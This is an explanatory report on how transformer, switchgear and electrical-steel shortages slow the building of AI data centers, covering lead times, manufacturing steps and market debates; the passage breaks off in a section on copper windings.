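# Power equipment shortages as a limit on how fast AI data centers can be built

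## How power reaches an AI data center and why one late part delays it

An AI data center is a building or campus full of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The largest now use as much electricity as a city. The developer Crusoe built a campus at Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI that needs about 1.2 gigawatts (GW). The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Electricity travels from the power plant to the chips through a series of heavy electrical machines, chiefly transformers and switchgear, whose makers have not kept up with orders. The International Energy Agency found that average waits for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) cite that finding in *From Grid to Chip* and add that developers typically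 take 18 to 36 months to build a data center, and that some have finished one and then could not connect it to power.

### From the generator to the chip

The chain has many steps because long-distance lines run at very high voltage, while chips run on less than one volt. The power a wire carries is its voltage times its current, but the energy it loses as heat rises with the square of the current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less loss. A line that delivers 1 GW at 345 kilovolts (kV) needs roughly 1,700 amperes in each of its three conductors. At 34.5 kV, it would need ten times the current and lose a hundred times the energy in the same wire. The voltage therefore goes up once, near the power plant, and comes down several times on the way to the rack.

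At the power plant, a turbine turns a generator, which usually produces electricity at 10 to 25 kV. A generator step-up transformer raises that to the voltage of the transmission line. Inside the transformer, alternating current in one coil magnetizes a steel core, and the changing magnetism induces a voltage in a second coil. The ratio of turns between the coils sets the ratio of voltages. At a storage site described in Mortenson's *Jaguar Energy Storage Project*, the main transformers raise 34.5 kV to 345 kV. Without a step-up transformer, the plant can run but can't deliver its output to the line.

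The line ends at a substation on or beside the campus. A 400-megawatt (MW) campus already needs its own high-voltage substation, fed by several 230 or 345 kV lines, so that losing any one piece of equipment does not shut down the site, according to POWER Magazine's *Data Centers and the Grid*. High-voltage circuit breakers sit between the lines and the transformers. When a short circuit causes a surge of current, a breaker opens within a fraction of a second. No utility will energize a substation without breakers, because a single fault could wreck a transformer and disturb the grid for everyone nearby.

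Substation transformers then lower the voltage. Engineers rate them in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt for most loads. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, calculates that a campus with 500 MW of computing would need three 250 MVA transformers plus a spare, feeding twenty 50 MVA transformers. A gigawatt of computing would need about twice as many.

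From here on the power is at medium voltage, commonly 13.8 or 34.5 kV. Medium-voltage switchgear, an assembly of breakers, switches and protective devices, splits the supply into separate feeders. Staff can shut off each feeder for repair, and each trips by itself in a fault. Without the switchgear, the substation is live but its output cannot be safely divided among the buildings.

Each feeder runs to building transformers, which lower the voltage to 480 volts in the United States. The Argonne design assigns one transformer to every 2.5 MW of computing, along with one standby generator and four battery-backed units called uninterruptible power supplies (UPS). A 1 GW data center therefore requires 400 transformers, 400 generators and 1,600 UPS modules. A standby generator, usually diesel, can run for a long time but takes a short while to start, and the UPS carries the load until it does,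 as *Beyond compute* (Zegeye, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) explains. The racks would work without either kind of backup, but operators treat both as indispensable because a brief dip in voltage can crash the servers.

In the rack, power supplies turn alternating current into direct current at about 48 volts, and small converters beside the chips lower it to less than one volt. At 48 volts, a one-megawatt rack would need about 20,000 amperes (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*), so the industry is moving to 800-volt direct current. NVIDIA plans full-scale production of 800-volt systems for 2027. The new design removes several conversions inside the building, but it still starts from a 13.8 kV alternating supply, and a campus that adopts it will need the same substation, large transformers and high-voltage breakers as before.

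### The latest item sets the date

Lead time is the time from a firm order to delivery. A backlog is the equipment that customers have ordered or reserved but the manufacturer has not yet delivered. Dividing the backlog by yearly output gives a rough lead time for the next customer. Long-lead equipment is equipment that a developer must order well before construction starts to avoid delaying the project.

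The links in the chain work in series, so a campus cannot start up on most of them. Energization, the moment a facility first receives power and can begin operating, follows a simple rule:

energization date = the latest, over all items, of (order date + lead time + installation time)

Project managers call the sequence of tasks that determines this latest date the critical path. Speeding up any other task does not bring that date forward. A late breaker can idle the whole project, even if it accounts for a tiny fraction of the cost.

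Suppose a building takes 20 months, and its substation needs a transformer that takes 128 weeks, or about 29 months, to arrive and an assumed two months to install and test. The 128-week figure was the US average lead time in a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025, as reported by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

*Illustration: months counted from the start of construction*

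| | Transformer ordered with the building | Transformer ordered a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Order date | 0 | −12 |
| Delivery | 29 | 17 |
| Transformer ready | 31 | 19 |
| Building ready | 20 | 20 |
| **Energization** | **31** | **20** |
| Months the building waits | 11 | 0 |

The earlier order saves eleven months without any faster building. Ordering two years ahead would save no more time, because the building is now the last item to be ready. If the campus also had its own power plant, however, the plant's step-up transformer could have a lead time of 144 weeks, or about 33 months. Even if ordered a year ahead, it would not be ready until month 23, and whatever depends on the plant would start three months late. Ordering early is also a risk, because the buyer must settle the equipment's voltage and rating and commit money to it, perhaps before holding a permit for the site.

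Real campuses open in stages, and the rule applies to each stage. Abilene is the best-documented case. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images and public filings to date the work. It reports that workers began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024 and that the first was fully operational around late September 2025, about 16 months later. Crusoe (2025) reports that the first two buildings had power within a year of the start. A gap between power and full operation is plausible because crews still have to install and test the chips after the power comes on. Builders finished the shells fastest, enclosing each one in less than eight weeks, according to the trade magazine ENR.

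That pace was useful because a substation already existed. Contractors had built a 200 MW, 138 kV substation in 2022, two years before the first building, and expanded it in 2024, but it could supply only the first two buildings. The other six needed a second substation of 1 GW at 345 kV. Both substations appear in Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*. In September 2025, when the first building was already running, the larger substation was still unfinished. It first looked complete in satellite images from July 2026.

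Crusoe added a gas-fired power plant on the site. ENR reports its capacity as 340 MW, while *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) gives 300 MW and includes a Crusoe executive's description of the plant as a supplement to limited utility power until more grid capacity arrives. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all eight buildings were operating, with 824 MW of computing load. A developer can therefore shorten the critical path by replacing one item with another if it can get the replacement, but gas turbines now have long waits too.

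### Equipment, electricity, connection and permits

News reports often blame every delay of this kind on a "power shortage", a phrase that covers at least four different problems. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A useful test for an equipment shortage is whether the project would start sooner if a spare transformer arrived tomorrow.

In an equipment shortage, the utility has approved and funded the project and enough power plants are running, but the site is still waiting for a factory to ship a machine it needs.

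New transformers alone cannot fix a shortage of electricity, because a region with that problem lacks enough power plants to serve the load at peak times. PJM, the largest US grid operator, holds auctions in which it pays plants in advance to be available. TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* reports that this summer's auction fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability target.

Before a grid operator connects a large new load, its engineers must model how the load will change flows across the network and which lines or substations need upgrading. Projects wait in a connection queue because the operator has far more requests than its engineers can study. By August 2026 the queue at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, held more than 1,800 projects requesting over 474 GW, compared with an all-time peak demand of a little over 90 GW. Many of those projects will never be built, and when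 ERCOT sorted them in September it put only 66.4 GW in its top tier.

A project can have all of its building permits and still have no grid connection. In August this year, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, paused its group study of large loads and its approvals to energize data centers of 75 MW or more. In September the governor had the state's environmental agency stop issuing permits to these data centers. The agency resumed in mid-November, which led to reports that the freeze was over. But according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, there was no public sign as of late November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause.

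Oracle's 1.3 GW campus at Port Washington, Wisconsin, is waiting for approval of a transmission line. Two of its buildings were enclosed by September 2026. That month, state regulators closed the case on the line without a decision, after its developer had filed 564 additional documents. The developer refiled eight days later, which restarted the legal time limit for a decision. Full power could slip to about April 2029, according to TechRadar's *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029*. Until the regulators rule, having more transformers would not bring that date forward.

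Song and colleagues list the time from planning a data center to connecting it as 2 years in Mumbai, 2.5 in Dallas, 7 in Virginia and 10 in Amsterdam. Manufacturers sell large transformers on a world market, so equipment lead times should not differ fivefold between cities. Most of the difference must come from queues, permits and crowded networks. The wait for equipment is more like a minimum for all of these times, and it matters most where the other obstacles are small.

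The causes of delay can also add to one another, though, mainly because of when equipment is ordered. A connection study often ends with a list of upgrades, each needing breakers and transformers that nobody has bought yet. Utilities hesitate to buy early because they may not recover the money. A data center executive explains in POWER Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid* that if a utility spends $500 million on transmission and its regulator later finds the expense unjustified, the utility cannot recover it. When buyers wait for approval before ordering, the two delays add up instead of overlapping, so a three-year queue followed by a 29-month wait for a transformer takes more than five years.

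People also disagree about which constraint matters most. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity and that the problem is connecting new loads and new plants to the grid. That seems right for much of the country, since networks sized for a few peak hours have spare capacity the rest of the time. The argument is harder to defend for PJM after an auction that missed its target, and the same essay cites ERCOT's forecast that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

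### Two decades of flat demand

The delays are worse because equipment suppliers had little reason to expand while electricity demand was flat. US electricity consumption was essentially flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025). More efficient appliances and a shift from manufacturing to services offset growth in population and the economy. In the 1950s, by contrast, demand rose by 8.5 percent a year. Utilities came out of the 1980s and 1990s with spare capacity, and the industry then "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", consultant Rob Gramlich says in Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026).

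Electricity consumption is growing again, at a little under 2 percent a year. The EIA forecasts that it will rise from a record 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 to 4,270 billion in 2026 and 4,349 billion in 2027, the Arizona Daily Star reports. Even growth this modest can sharply increase orders for transformers. Suppose a transformer lasts 40 years. When demand is flat, utilities replace one in forty each year, or 2.5 percent of the stock, and manufacturers size their plants for that. If demand then grows by 2 percent a year, utilities need to buy 4.5 percent, and orders rise by 80 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but the same effect applies to other long-lived equipment. Its makers depend on orders for both replacement and growth, and for twenty years most of their orders were for replacement.

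Flat demand is only part of the explanation. Utilities' yearly investment in local distribution grids rose by 160 percent between 2003 and 2023, and their transmission spending nearly tripled, according to EIA figures that Foley & Lardner cite. Some of that money went into replacing old equipment and hardening lines against storms, and part of the increase came from rising prices. Manufacturers therefore did not lack business, but they had no reason to expect hundreds of requests for very large machines at once. A utility used to receive one or two applications a year from large new customers, and now receives 40 to 50.

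## Large power transformers: how they are made and why they take years

A large power transformer, commonly defined as one rated at 100 MVA or more, takes months to build, but buyers wait years for delivery. Transformer buyers waited around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks on average in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Most of the added time is spent waiting for a production slot and bought-in parts, not on slower factory work. A few steps that manufacturers cannot easily speed up or duplicate limit how quickly they can clear the queue.

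### How a transformer works

The ratio of turns in a transformer's two coils, or windings, fixes only the ratio of its voltages. The core determines how many turns each winding needs, because every turn around it adds the same voltage:

volts per turn = 4.44 × f × B × A

Here f is the frequency of the current (60 hertz in the United States), B is the peak magnetic flux density in the steel, in tesla, and A is the cross-section of the core in square meters. Core steel saturates at about 2 tesla, so designers usually limit B to about 1.7. A core of 0.7 square meters gives about 317 volts per turn. In a common arrangement, each high-voltage winding of a 345 kV three-phase transformer has about 199 kV across it and needs about 630 turns, while a 34.5 kV winding needs 63. With a thicker core, the windings need fewer turns, so a designer can use more steel and less copper, or the reverse.

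A solid steel core would act like a short-circuited winding, and the currents circulating in it would waste power as heat. Manufacturers therefore build the core from thousands of thin, coated sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. This silicon steel magnetizes with little loss, but it also has supply problems. The windings form concentric cylinders around the upright legs of the core. Paper covers the copper conductor, and pressboard, a dense board of similar fiber, separates the windings from each other and from the core.

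All of this sits in a steel tank full of oil. The oil soaks into the paper, allowing it to withstand far more voltage than it could in air, and carries heat to radiators on the outside. A 250 MVA transformer that loses only 0.4 percent of its power at full load gives off a megawatt of heat.

Bushings carry the conductors through the grounded wall of the tank. Each one contains many layers of insulation with foil between them to spread the voltage evenly, and at 345 kV it is several meters long. A tap changer corrects for drift in the grid's voltage by adding or removing turns in a winding. A typical American model that works under load can adjust the voltage by up to 10 percent in either direction, in 32 steps, and must move between steps without interrupting the current.

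### Building one

The buyer specifies the voltages, the rating, the acceptable losses and noise, and how much the transformer must limit the current in a fault. Engineers then calculate the electric fields, the heating and the mechanical forces of a short circuit, and send drawings to the buyer for approval. The supply of engineers who can do this limits how many orders a factory can accept. BloombergNEF analyst Eva Gonzalez Isla says in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that the time needed to train them in custom designs slows expansion. American utilities add to the engineers' work by asking for special versions of even small parts, which is the argument for standard designs.

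Once the buyer approves the drawings, machines cut the core steel into sheets with angled ends, so that the magnetism passes smoothly around the corners. Workers stack the sheets on a large table, overlapping the joints, and clamp the stack before a crane tips it upright. Even small gaps or rough edges raise the energy losses that the manufacturer has guaranteed to limit. Output at this step depends on cutting lines, floor space and the supply of steel.

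Other workers wind the coils at the same time. A winder guides paper-covered copper onto a turning cylinder, fits pressboard spacers between the layers, and regularly swaps the positions of the parallel strands so that they share the current equally. A large coil can take days or weeks to wind. Much of this work is still done by hand because designs differ between orders. S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026) describes skilled engineers physically winding the copper.

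Winders are hard to find. US manufacturers name a lack of workers as one of the largest obstacles to expansion, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a council of executives that advises the US president. The council blames the demands of training, the working conditions and the location of some plants in rural areas with few workers. It adds that some plants could produce more if they could staff another shift or weekend work. Copper conductor may also limit production because it has to meet narrow specifications for each winding, according to Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske's *Transformer troubles*.

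A crane lowers the finished coils over the legs of the core, and workers close the core at the top and connect the leads and the tap changer. The assembly then goes into a drying oven, because the new paper and pressboard insulation is several percent water by weight, and even a little leftover water weakens it. In one common method, hot kerosene vapor condenses on the assembly and heats it throughout, and vacuum pumps draw the water out. A big unit can occupy the oven for a week or more. At one week per unit, an oven can dry at most 52 units a year, and hiring more winders doesn't raise that limit.

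After drying, workers must retighten the windings and close the tank quickly, before the paper absorbs moisture from the air. They then pump out the air, slowly fill the tank with dry, degassed oil, and let the transformer stand, often for days, so that the oil reaches every pocket. A trapped bubble can start small electrical discharges that erode the insulation.

The transformer then goes to a test bay, a large hall with its own high-voltage supply and shielding against electrical noise. Technicians measure its losses, run it hot for hours, and apply voltages well above normal. For a 345 kV unit, the pulse that imitates lightning can exceed a million volts. The bay typically takes one large unit at a time. If a unit fails, workers must drain, open and repair it, then dry and test it again, which delays the orders waiting for the oven and the bay.

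Factories cannot quickly add capacity at these steps either. Bruno Melles, who runs the transformer business of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, told pv magazine that factory equipment can take two to four years to get, especially the specialized systems for making large power transformers.

Waiting for bought-in parts can delay a transformer even when the factory has spare workers and a free oven. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, interviews the chief executive of Trench Group, a bushing manufacturer, and gives bushing lead times of two years. A transformer maker that orders these bushings only after receiving its own order therefore needs at least two years to deliver. Like transformers, bushings must be wound, dried and tested at high voltage, so their makers face many of the same limits. The Korean manufacturer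 Hyosung has signed a contract with Trench to secure bushings for 765 kV, the highest voltage on the US grid, according to Transformer Technology's *Hyosung and Trench Sign 765 kV Bushing Supply Deal*. Only a handful of specialist firms make tap changers for large units, and Germany's Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen is the best known.

A finished transformer can weigh up to 450 metric tons. Crews usually drain the oil, remove the bushings and radiators, and fill the tank with dry gas before shipping. The transformer travels by ship or barge, on special rail cars, or on trailers with dozens of axles, and the carrier must obtain permits and find a route whose bridges can bear the weight. At the site, another crew reassembles the transformer, refills it with oil under vacuum and tests it again. Transport and installation add weeks or months, but they do not explain a wait of years.

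### How long buyers wait

Lead times in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, down ten and four weeks from the first quarter, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). In 2024 the average for the two types together was about 150 weeks, according to Schwartz's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, also from Wood Mackenzie.

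The 2025 averages come from the consultancy's benchmarking service, and the consultancy does not name the companies that supplied the data in its published summary. It also groups transformers by type, not by voltage or size. A 20 MVA unit for a suburban substation and a 500 MVA unit for a transmission hub can both count toward the 128-week average, so the largest transformers probably take longer than that.

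Most of the longer waits in news reports are extremes. NIAC's range of two to four years in 2024 came from executives of two manufacturers, and its five-year figure came from a single American plant. The 40 months that Hitachi Energy's chief executive gave in January 2026 is the upper end for one company. The four years that pv magazine reported in May came from PwC analysts describing high-capacity units. In *Europe's Power Grid Challenge*, Daemers (2026) also gives four years, citing the International Energy Agency, and says major manufacturers' order books are full until the end of the decade.

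On November 3, 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the broadest survey from the second half of the year, with answers from 27 operators. *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*, by Chen Li, reports that the survey found lead times had generally passed 36 months for units of 245 to 420 kV and four years for some phase-shifting transformers, which steer power between parallel lines. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures, with more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.

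*Reported lead times for power transformers*

| Source | Date | Equipment | Lead time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIAC | 2024 | Transformers for US buyers | 2–4 years; 5 at one plant | Range and extreme |
| Wood Mackenzie | Q2 2025 | US power transformers | 128 weeks (29 months) | Average |
| Wood Mackenzie | Q2 2025 | US generator step-up transformers | 144 weeks (33 months) | Average |
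| S&P Global | January 2026 | Hitachi Energy's large transformers | Up to 40 months | Upper end, one maker |
| pv magazine | May 2026 | High-capacity units, US | Up to 4 years | Extreme |
| Chen Li | November 2026 | European units, 245–420 kV | Over 36 months | Typical, 27 operators |
| Rystad Energy | Outlook for 2026 | Most units; the largest | Over 12 months; over 24 | Lower bounds |

The four-year waits of 2026 do not show that the shortage has worsened. Wood Mackenzie's range of waits for large units already reached 210 weeks, or four years, when its average was 120 weeks. Average US waits fell between 2024 and mid-2025, while the longest waits have stayed about the same.

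### Demand, deficits and prices

American demand for power transformers rose by 116 percent between 2019 and 2025, and demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274 percent. Wood Mackenzie attributes most of the rise in step-up demand to wind and solar farms, each of which needs one. Solar also needs more transformer capacity than a conventional plant to deliver the same energy. In NIAC's example, 5,000 MW of solar panels running at 18 percent of capacity produce as much in a year as a 1,000 MW conventional plant running at 90 percent. AI developers who build their own power plants need step-up transformers too, so they join a queue that renewable energy companies had already lengthened.

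Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025. *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (Cuthrell, 2025) reports the firm's estimate for step-up transformers as 47 percent. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* gives 39 percent for power transformers and 100 percent for step-up transformers that year, apparently because it divides the gap by supply instead of demand. It puts the shortage at 7,373 power transformers and 736 step-up transformers.

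These estimates are hard to reconcile with the lead times. If factories received 100 orders a year and shipped 70, their backlog would grow each year by 43 percent of annual output, adding about 22 weeks to the wait. Instead, the average wait fell. Wood Mackenzie's definition of a deficit accounts for the existing backlog, so the 30 percent probably reflects old orders as well as new ones, and perhaps projects whose owners have not ordered yet. The figure is better evidence that the market is tight than of how many transformers will never arrive. Wood Mackenzie expects the shortfall to shrink to 5 percent for power transformers and 14 percent for step-up units by 2030, as factories expand and support for renewable energy declines.

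Rising prices are further evidence that the market tightened. Since 2019, prices have risen 77 percent for power transformers and 45 percent for step-up transformers, according to Thomas and colleagues. BloombergNEF's figure for the US market is 79 percent. Part of this is general inflation. Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026) finds a real increase of roughly 40 percent between 2020 and 2024 for both large and distribution transformers. Consumer prices rose by about a fifth in those years, so the increase before adjusting for inflation was nearly 70 percent. Increases slowed in 2025, when about 30 price indices for transformers and switchgear rose by an average of 1 to 3 percent, according to the trade outlet Power Peak Digest.

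### Distribution transformers

Reports of a "transformer shortage" often group large units with distribution transformers, the small ones on poles and concrete pads near customers. US law defines distribution transformers as having an input of 34.5 kV or less and an output of 600 volts or less, and the Energy Department limits their capacity to 5 MVA. Between 60 and 80 million are in service, and the department counted 34 manufacturers in the American market in 2024.

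The supply of distribution transformers has eased. According to Cuthrell, average lead times peaked at more than 100 weeks in 2023 and fell to 30 weeks, or about seven months, by the second quarter of 2025. The Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* gives a 2019 baseline of three to six months. Schwartz explains that utilities stockpiled pole-mounted units in 2022 and 2023 and then ordered fewer. Manufacturers also added shifts. Extra shifts help less in a large-transformer factory if its oven and test bay already run day and night.

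The improvement is weaker for the type that data centers use most. The building transformers on a campus are generally small enough to fall within the federal definition, and many are three-phase pad-mounted units. Average lead times for these units rose from 30 to 46 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage to grow from about 27,500 units in 2025 to 43,700 in 2030. But most data centers take longer than 46 weeks to build, so a developer who orders these transformers at the start should rarely have to wait for them.

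### The argument that buyers cause the shortage

In POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* (January 2026), Patrick Tarver, who owns the transformer broker Bolt Electrical, says, "There is not a shortage." He says he can deliver a standard substation power transformer in any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the initial drawings, and that other brokers can do the same. He adds 12 to 15 percent to the factory's price and says the total is still well below what the largest manufacturers charge.

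Tarver argues that utilities and their contractors buy from a short list of approved manufacturers, and that their internal rules keep other suppliers from reaching anyone who could change the list. The approved factories then fill up while others have open production slots. Tarver sells access to those other factories, so he has an interest in this argument. POWER Magazine calls his account difficult to validate and notes that utilities have legitimate reasons for caution, including technical standards, testing, cybersecurity and domestic-content rules. A utility may depend on a transformer for 40 years, so a cheap unit that fails early can cost far more than it saved.

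Tarver's 14 months is shorter than the 29-month average partly because the two are measured from different dates. Wood Mackenzie counts from receipt of the order, while Tarver counts from approval of the drawings, which can come months later for a custom unit. Allowing six months for design would bring his figure to 18 to 20 months, still well below the average. Rystad's finding that most units take more than 12 months is consistent with deliveries that fast. At the highest voltages, though, the two-year wait for bushings makes his promise doubtful unless the factory already has them in stock or on order.

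The history of lead times is evidence against procurement as the main cause. Utilities were already cautious buyers in 2020, when transformers arrived within months. The change since then has been higher demand. Waits for distribution transformers, which the same utilities buy, fell by more than two-thirds from their peak without any known overhaul of vendor lists. American buyers are also open to foreign suppliers, since imports make up about 80 percent of US power transformer supply. European grid operators buy under different rules, and manufacturers told NIAC that European utilities commit to purchases five to ten years ahead, yet their waits for large units are now more than three years too.

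Prices give Tarver more support. He says that manufacturers exaggerate shortages of materials "to drive pricing". Schwartz found that since 2020 the price of power transformers had risen by 70 to 75 percent, while manufacturers' margins on them had quadrupled to about 20 percent of the sale price. On those numbers, wider margins account for roughly 35 to 40 percent of the price increase. But manufacturers can also charge more when a shortage is real, so high margins fit either explanation.

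A customer's buying practices affect how long it waits. Schwartz found that buyers who regularly share their plans with manufacturers fared better. Some commit to volumes years ahead, specifying only basic characteristics, and settle the details 16 weeks before production starts. This approach relies on closer ties with familiar suppliers, which is almost the opposite of what Tarver advises. His approach may still work for a single campus that needs four large transformers and can accept an unfamiliar factory, but if hundreds of buyers tried it at once, they would soon fill those factories' open production slots.

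## Electrical steel, copper and other transformer materials

A transformer factory that adds winders, ovens and test bays also needs more copper, and more grain-oriented steel for the cores. Alimento (2026), in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain*, calls this steel one of the chief bottlenecks. Yao and Dvorkin (2026) of Johns Hopkins University, in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, expect copper to run short first. Only a few mills in the world can make the steel. Copper is a common metal, but transformer makers compete with many other industries for it.

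### Energy losses in the core

On a 60 hertz grid the magnetism in a transformer core reverses 120 times a second, and each reversal wastes energy in two ways. One is eddy currents, the circulating currents that manufacturers limit by building the core from thin sheets. For a thin sheet, the loss per cubic meter is:

eddy-current loss = π² × B² × f² × d² / (6 × ρ)

B is the peak flux density, f the frequency, d the thickness of the sheet and ρ the steel's electrical resistivity. Halving the thickness cuts the loss to a quarter. Adding about 3 percent silicon raises the resistivity of iron by a factor of four or five and cuts the loss by the same factor. At 1.7 tesla, a silicon steel sheet 0.23 millimeters thick loses about 0.25 watts per kilogram to eddy currents.

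The other loss is hysteresis. Steel consists of small regions called domains, each magnetized in one direction. When the current reverses, the boundaries between domains move and catch on impurities and places where crystals meet, and the energy that frees them becomes heat. Iron crystals are cubic and magnetize most easily along the cube's edges. The crystals in ordinary steel point in all directions, but nearly all of those in grain-oriented steel have an edge along the direction the mill rolled the sheet. Transformer makers cut the sheets so the magnetic field runs in that direction.

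A core with a cross-section of 0.7 square meters and 17.5 meters of legs and crosspieces contains about 94 metric tons of steel. A good grade loses roughly 1.1 watts per kilogram in total, so this core gives off about 100 kilowatts continuously, whether or not the transformer is carrying any load. Steel with three times the loss would waste another 70 million kilowatt-hours over 40 years, worth about $3.5 million at $50 a megawatt-hour. The non-oriented silicon steel in electric motors loses several times as much as the oriented kind, so transformer makers can't simply switch to it.

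### How mills align the crystals

The American metallurgist Norman Goss patented the basic process in 1934. A mill melts steel with about 3 percent silicon, since much more would make it too brittle to roll cold. The mill also adds traces of elements such as manganese and sulfur, which form fine particles in the steel. In the classic process, it then dissolves those particles by heating the slabs to 1,350 degrees Celsius or more, hotter than for ordinary steel, so that they form again, evenly spread, during hot rolling. Some of each slab's surface melts away at that temperature.

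Hot rolling brings the steel down to about 2 millimeters and cold rolling to between 0.2 and 0.3. A short anneal in damp hydrogen removes the carbon, and the mill coats the sheet with magnesium oxide and winds it into coils. It then heats the coils to about 1,200 degrees Celsius in a hydrogen furnace, which takes several days including cooling. Particles in the steel stop most crystals from growing, but a tiny minority that already point the right way grow through the rest until they are millimeters or centimeters wide. The hydrogen then removes the particles from the steel.

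During the long anneal, the magnesium oxide turns into a glassy film. The mill adds a second coating, which insulates each sheet from the next and keeps it under tension, lowering the loss a little more. For the best grades, a laser scribes fine lines across the sheet every few millimeters. The lines split the domains into narrower ones, so the domain boundaries move less far in each cycle and the loss typically falls by around a tenth. Heat erases the effect, so laser scribing suits the stacked cores of large transformers better than wound cores, which workers usually anneal after bending.

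An error in the chemistry of the melt may not show until the coils leave the last furnace weeks later, which makes the process hard to learn. The world market for this steel is also small, at a few million tons a year, compared with nearly two billion tons for all steel. Most of it comes from mills in China, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Russia. China alone accounts for over half of world output, according to Powell in *How Transformer Shortages and System Dynamics Threaten America’s AI Ambitions*. Recycling scrap cores doesn't remove the need for these mills, because remelting destroys the alignment, as Yao and Dvorkin point out.

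### The only American producer

The United States has one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs. Its Butler Works in Pennsylvania makes the steel, and a smaller plant at Zanesville, Ohio, finishes some of it. The last domestic competitor, Allegheny Technologies, left the business in 2016, when demand for transformers was flat and imported steel was cheap. In CBS News' *Energy Secretary Chris Wright talks steel tariffs*, chief executive Lourenco Goncalves says Butler had been due to close a few years ago and credits tariffs with saving it. He also argues that relying on imported steel would make the grid easier to hack, though this could apply to finished transformers with electronic controls but hardly to the steel itself.

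Cliffs is now expanding Butler in a $200 million project, with $75 million coming from the Energy Department, according to SteelOrbis' *Cleveland-Cliffs hosts US energy officials at Butler Works to showcase GOES expansion*. The department chose the project in 2024, under the previous administration, to cut industrial emissions. New induction furnaces will heat the slabs before hot rolling, which should waste less steel and improve its quality. Cliffs expects up to 25 percent more output when the work ends in early 2028. In 2025, it dropped a separate plan for a distribution transformer factory in Weirton, West Virginia.

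Cliffs has described the increase as a percentage, not in tons, but it is small compared with the growth in demand. Between 2019 and 2025, US demand for power transformers more than doubled, and demand for distribution transformers rose by 34 percent. POWER Magazine reports that American factories already depend on foreign electrical steel, finished cores and copper wire, and tariffs raise the price of all three. The largest transformers also need low-loss grades of steel that come mostly from mills in Asia and Europe, so extra steel from Butler would help the makers of those transformers only if it met the low-loss specifications.

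Most large transformers bought in the United States are imported with foreign steel already in their cores, so the Butler mill's capacity does not limit how many the country can buy. It matters more to plans for building transformers domestically, because every new factory must either share Butler's output or import its steel.

### Amorphous metal and the 2024 efficiency rule

The main substitute for grain-oriented steel is amorphous metal, an alloy of iron, boron and silicon. Manufacturers pour the molten alloy onto a spinning, cooled wheel, where it freezes too fast for crystals to form and comes off as a ribbon about 0.025 millimeters thick. Because the ribbon is so thin and its magnetism is so easy to reverse, an amorphous core typically loses 60 to 70 percent less energy than a conventional one.

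Amorphous metal has drawbacks in large transformers. It saturates at about 1.56 tesla, so designers usually stay near 1.35, compared with 1.7 for grain-oriented steel. To get the same volts per turn, the core must then be about 26 percent larger in cross-section, and each turn of copper around it about 12 percent longer. The ribbon is also brittle and at most about 20 centimeters wide. Workers can wind it into loops for a small core but can't easily stack it into a core weighing 90 tons. Manufacturers therefore use it almost entirely in distribution transformers. Its supply is narrow too, since the United States has only one producer, Metglas in South Carolina.

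The choice between grain-oriented steel and amorphous metal became a political dispute at the end of 2022, when the Energy Department proposed stricter efficiency standards for distribution transformers. Nearly all new units would have needed amorphous cores within three years. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith told the energy secretary that the department had "put the cart before the horse" by raising standards during a shortage, according to her office. The final rule, issued in April 2024, let about three-quarters of the market keep using grain-oriented steel and gave manufacturers five years to comply.

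The rule does not cover large power transformers, but it could affect their supply of steel. If makers of small transformers switched to amorphous metal, they would leave more grain-oriented steel for large ones. They would also take orders away from the Butler mill, perhaps enough to make it unprofitable, and Cliffs fought the original proposal on those grounds. McCormick (2026) reports in *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential* that the Energy Department was reconsidering the 2024 rule in August 2026.

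### Copper and insulation

Copper carries current with less loss than any other affordable metal. Aluminum has about 61 percent of copper's conductivity, so an aluminum winding needs 1.6 times the cross-section to match a copper one, though it weighs half as much. Many distribution transformers use aluminum. Makers of large units prefer copper because it keeps the windings compact and better withstands the forces of a short circuit.

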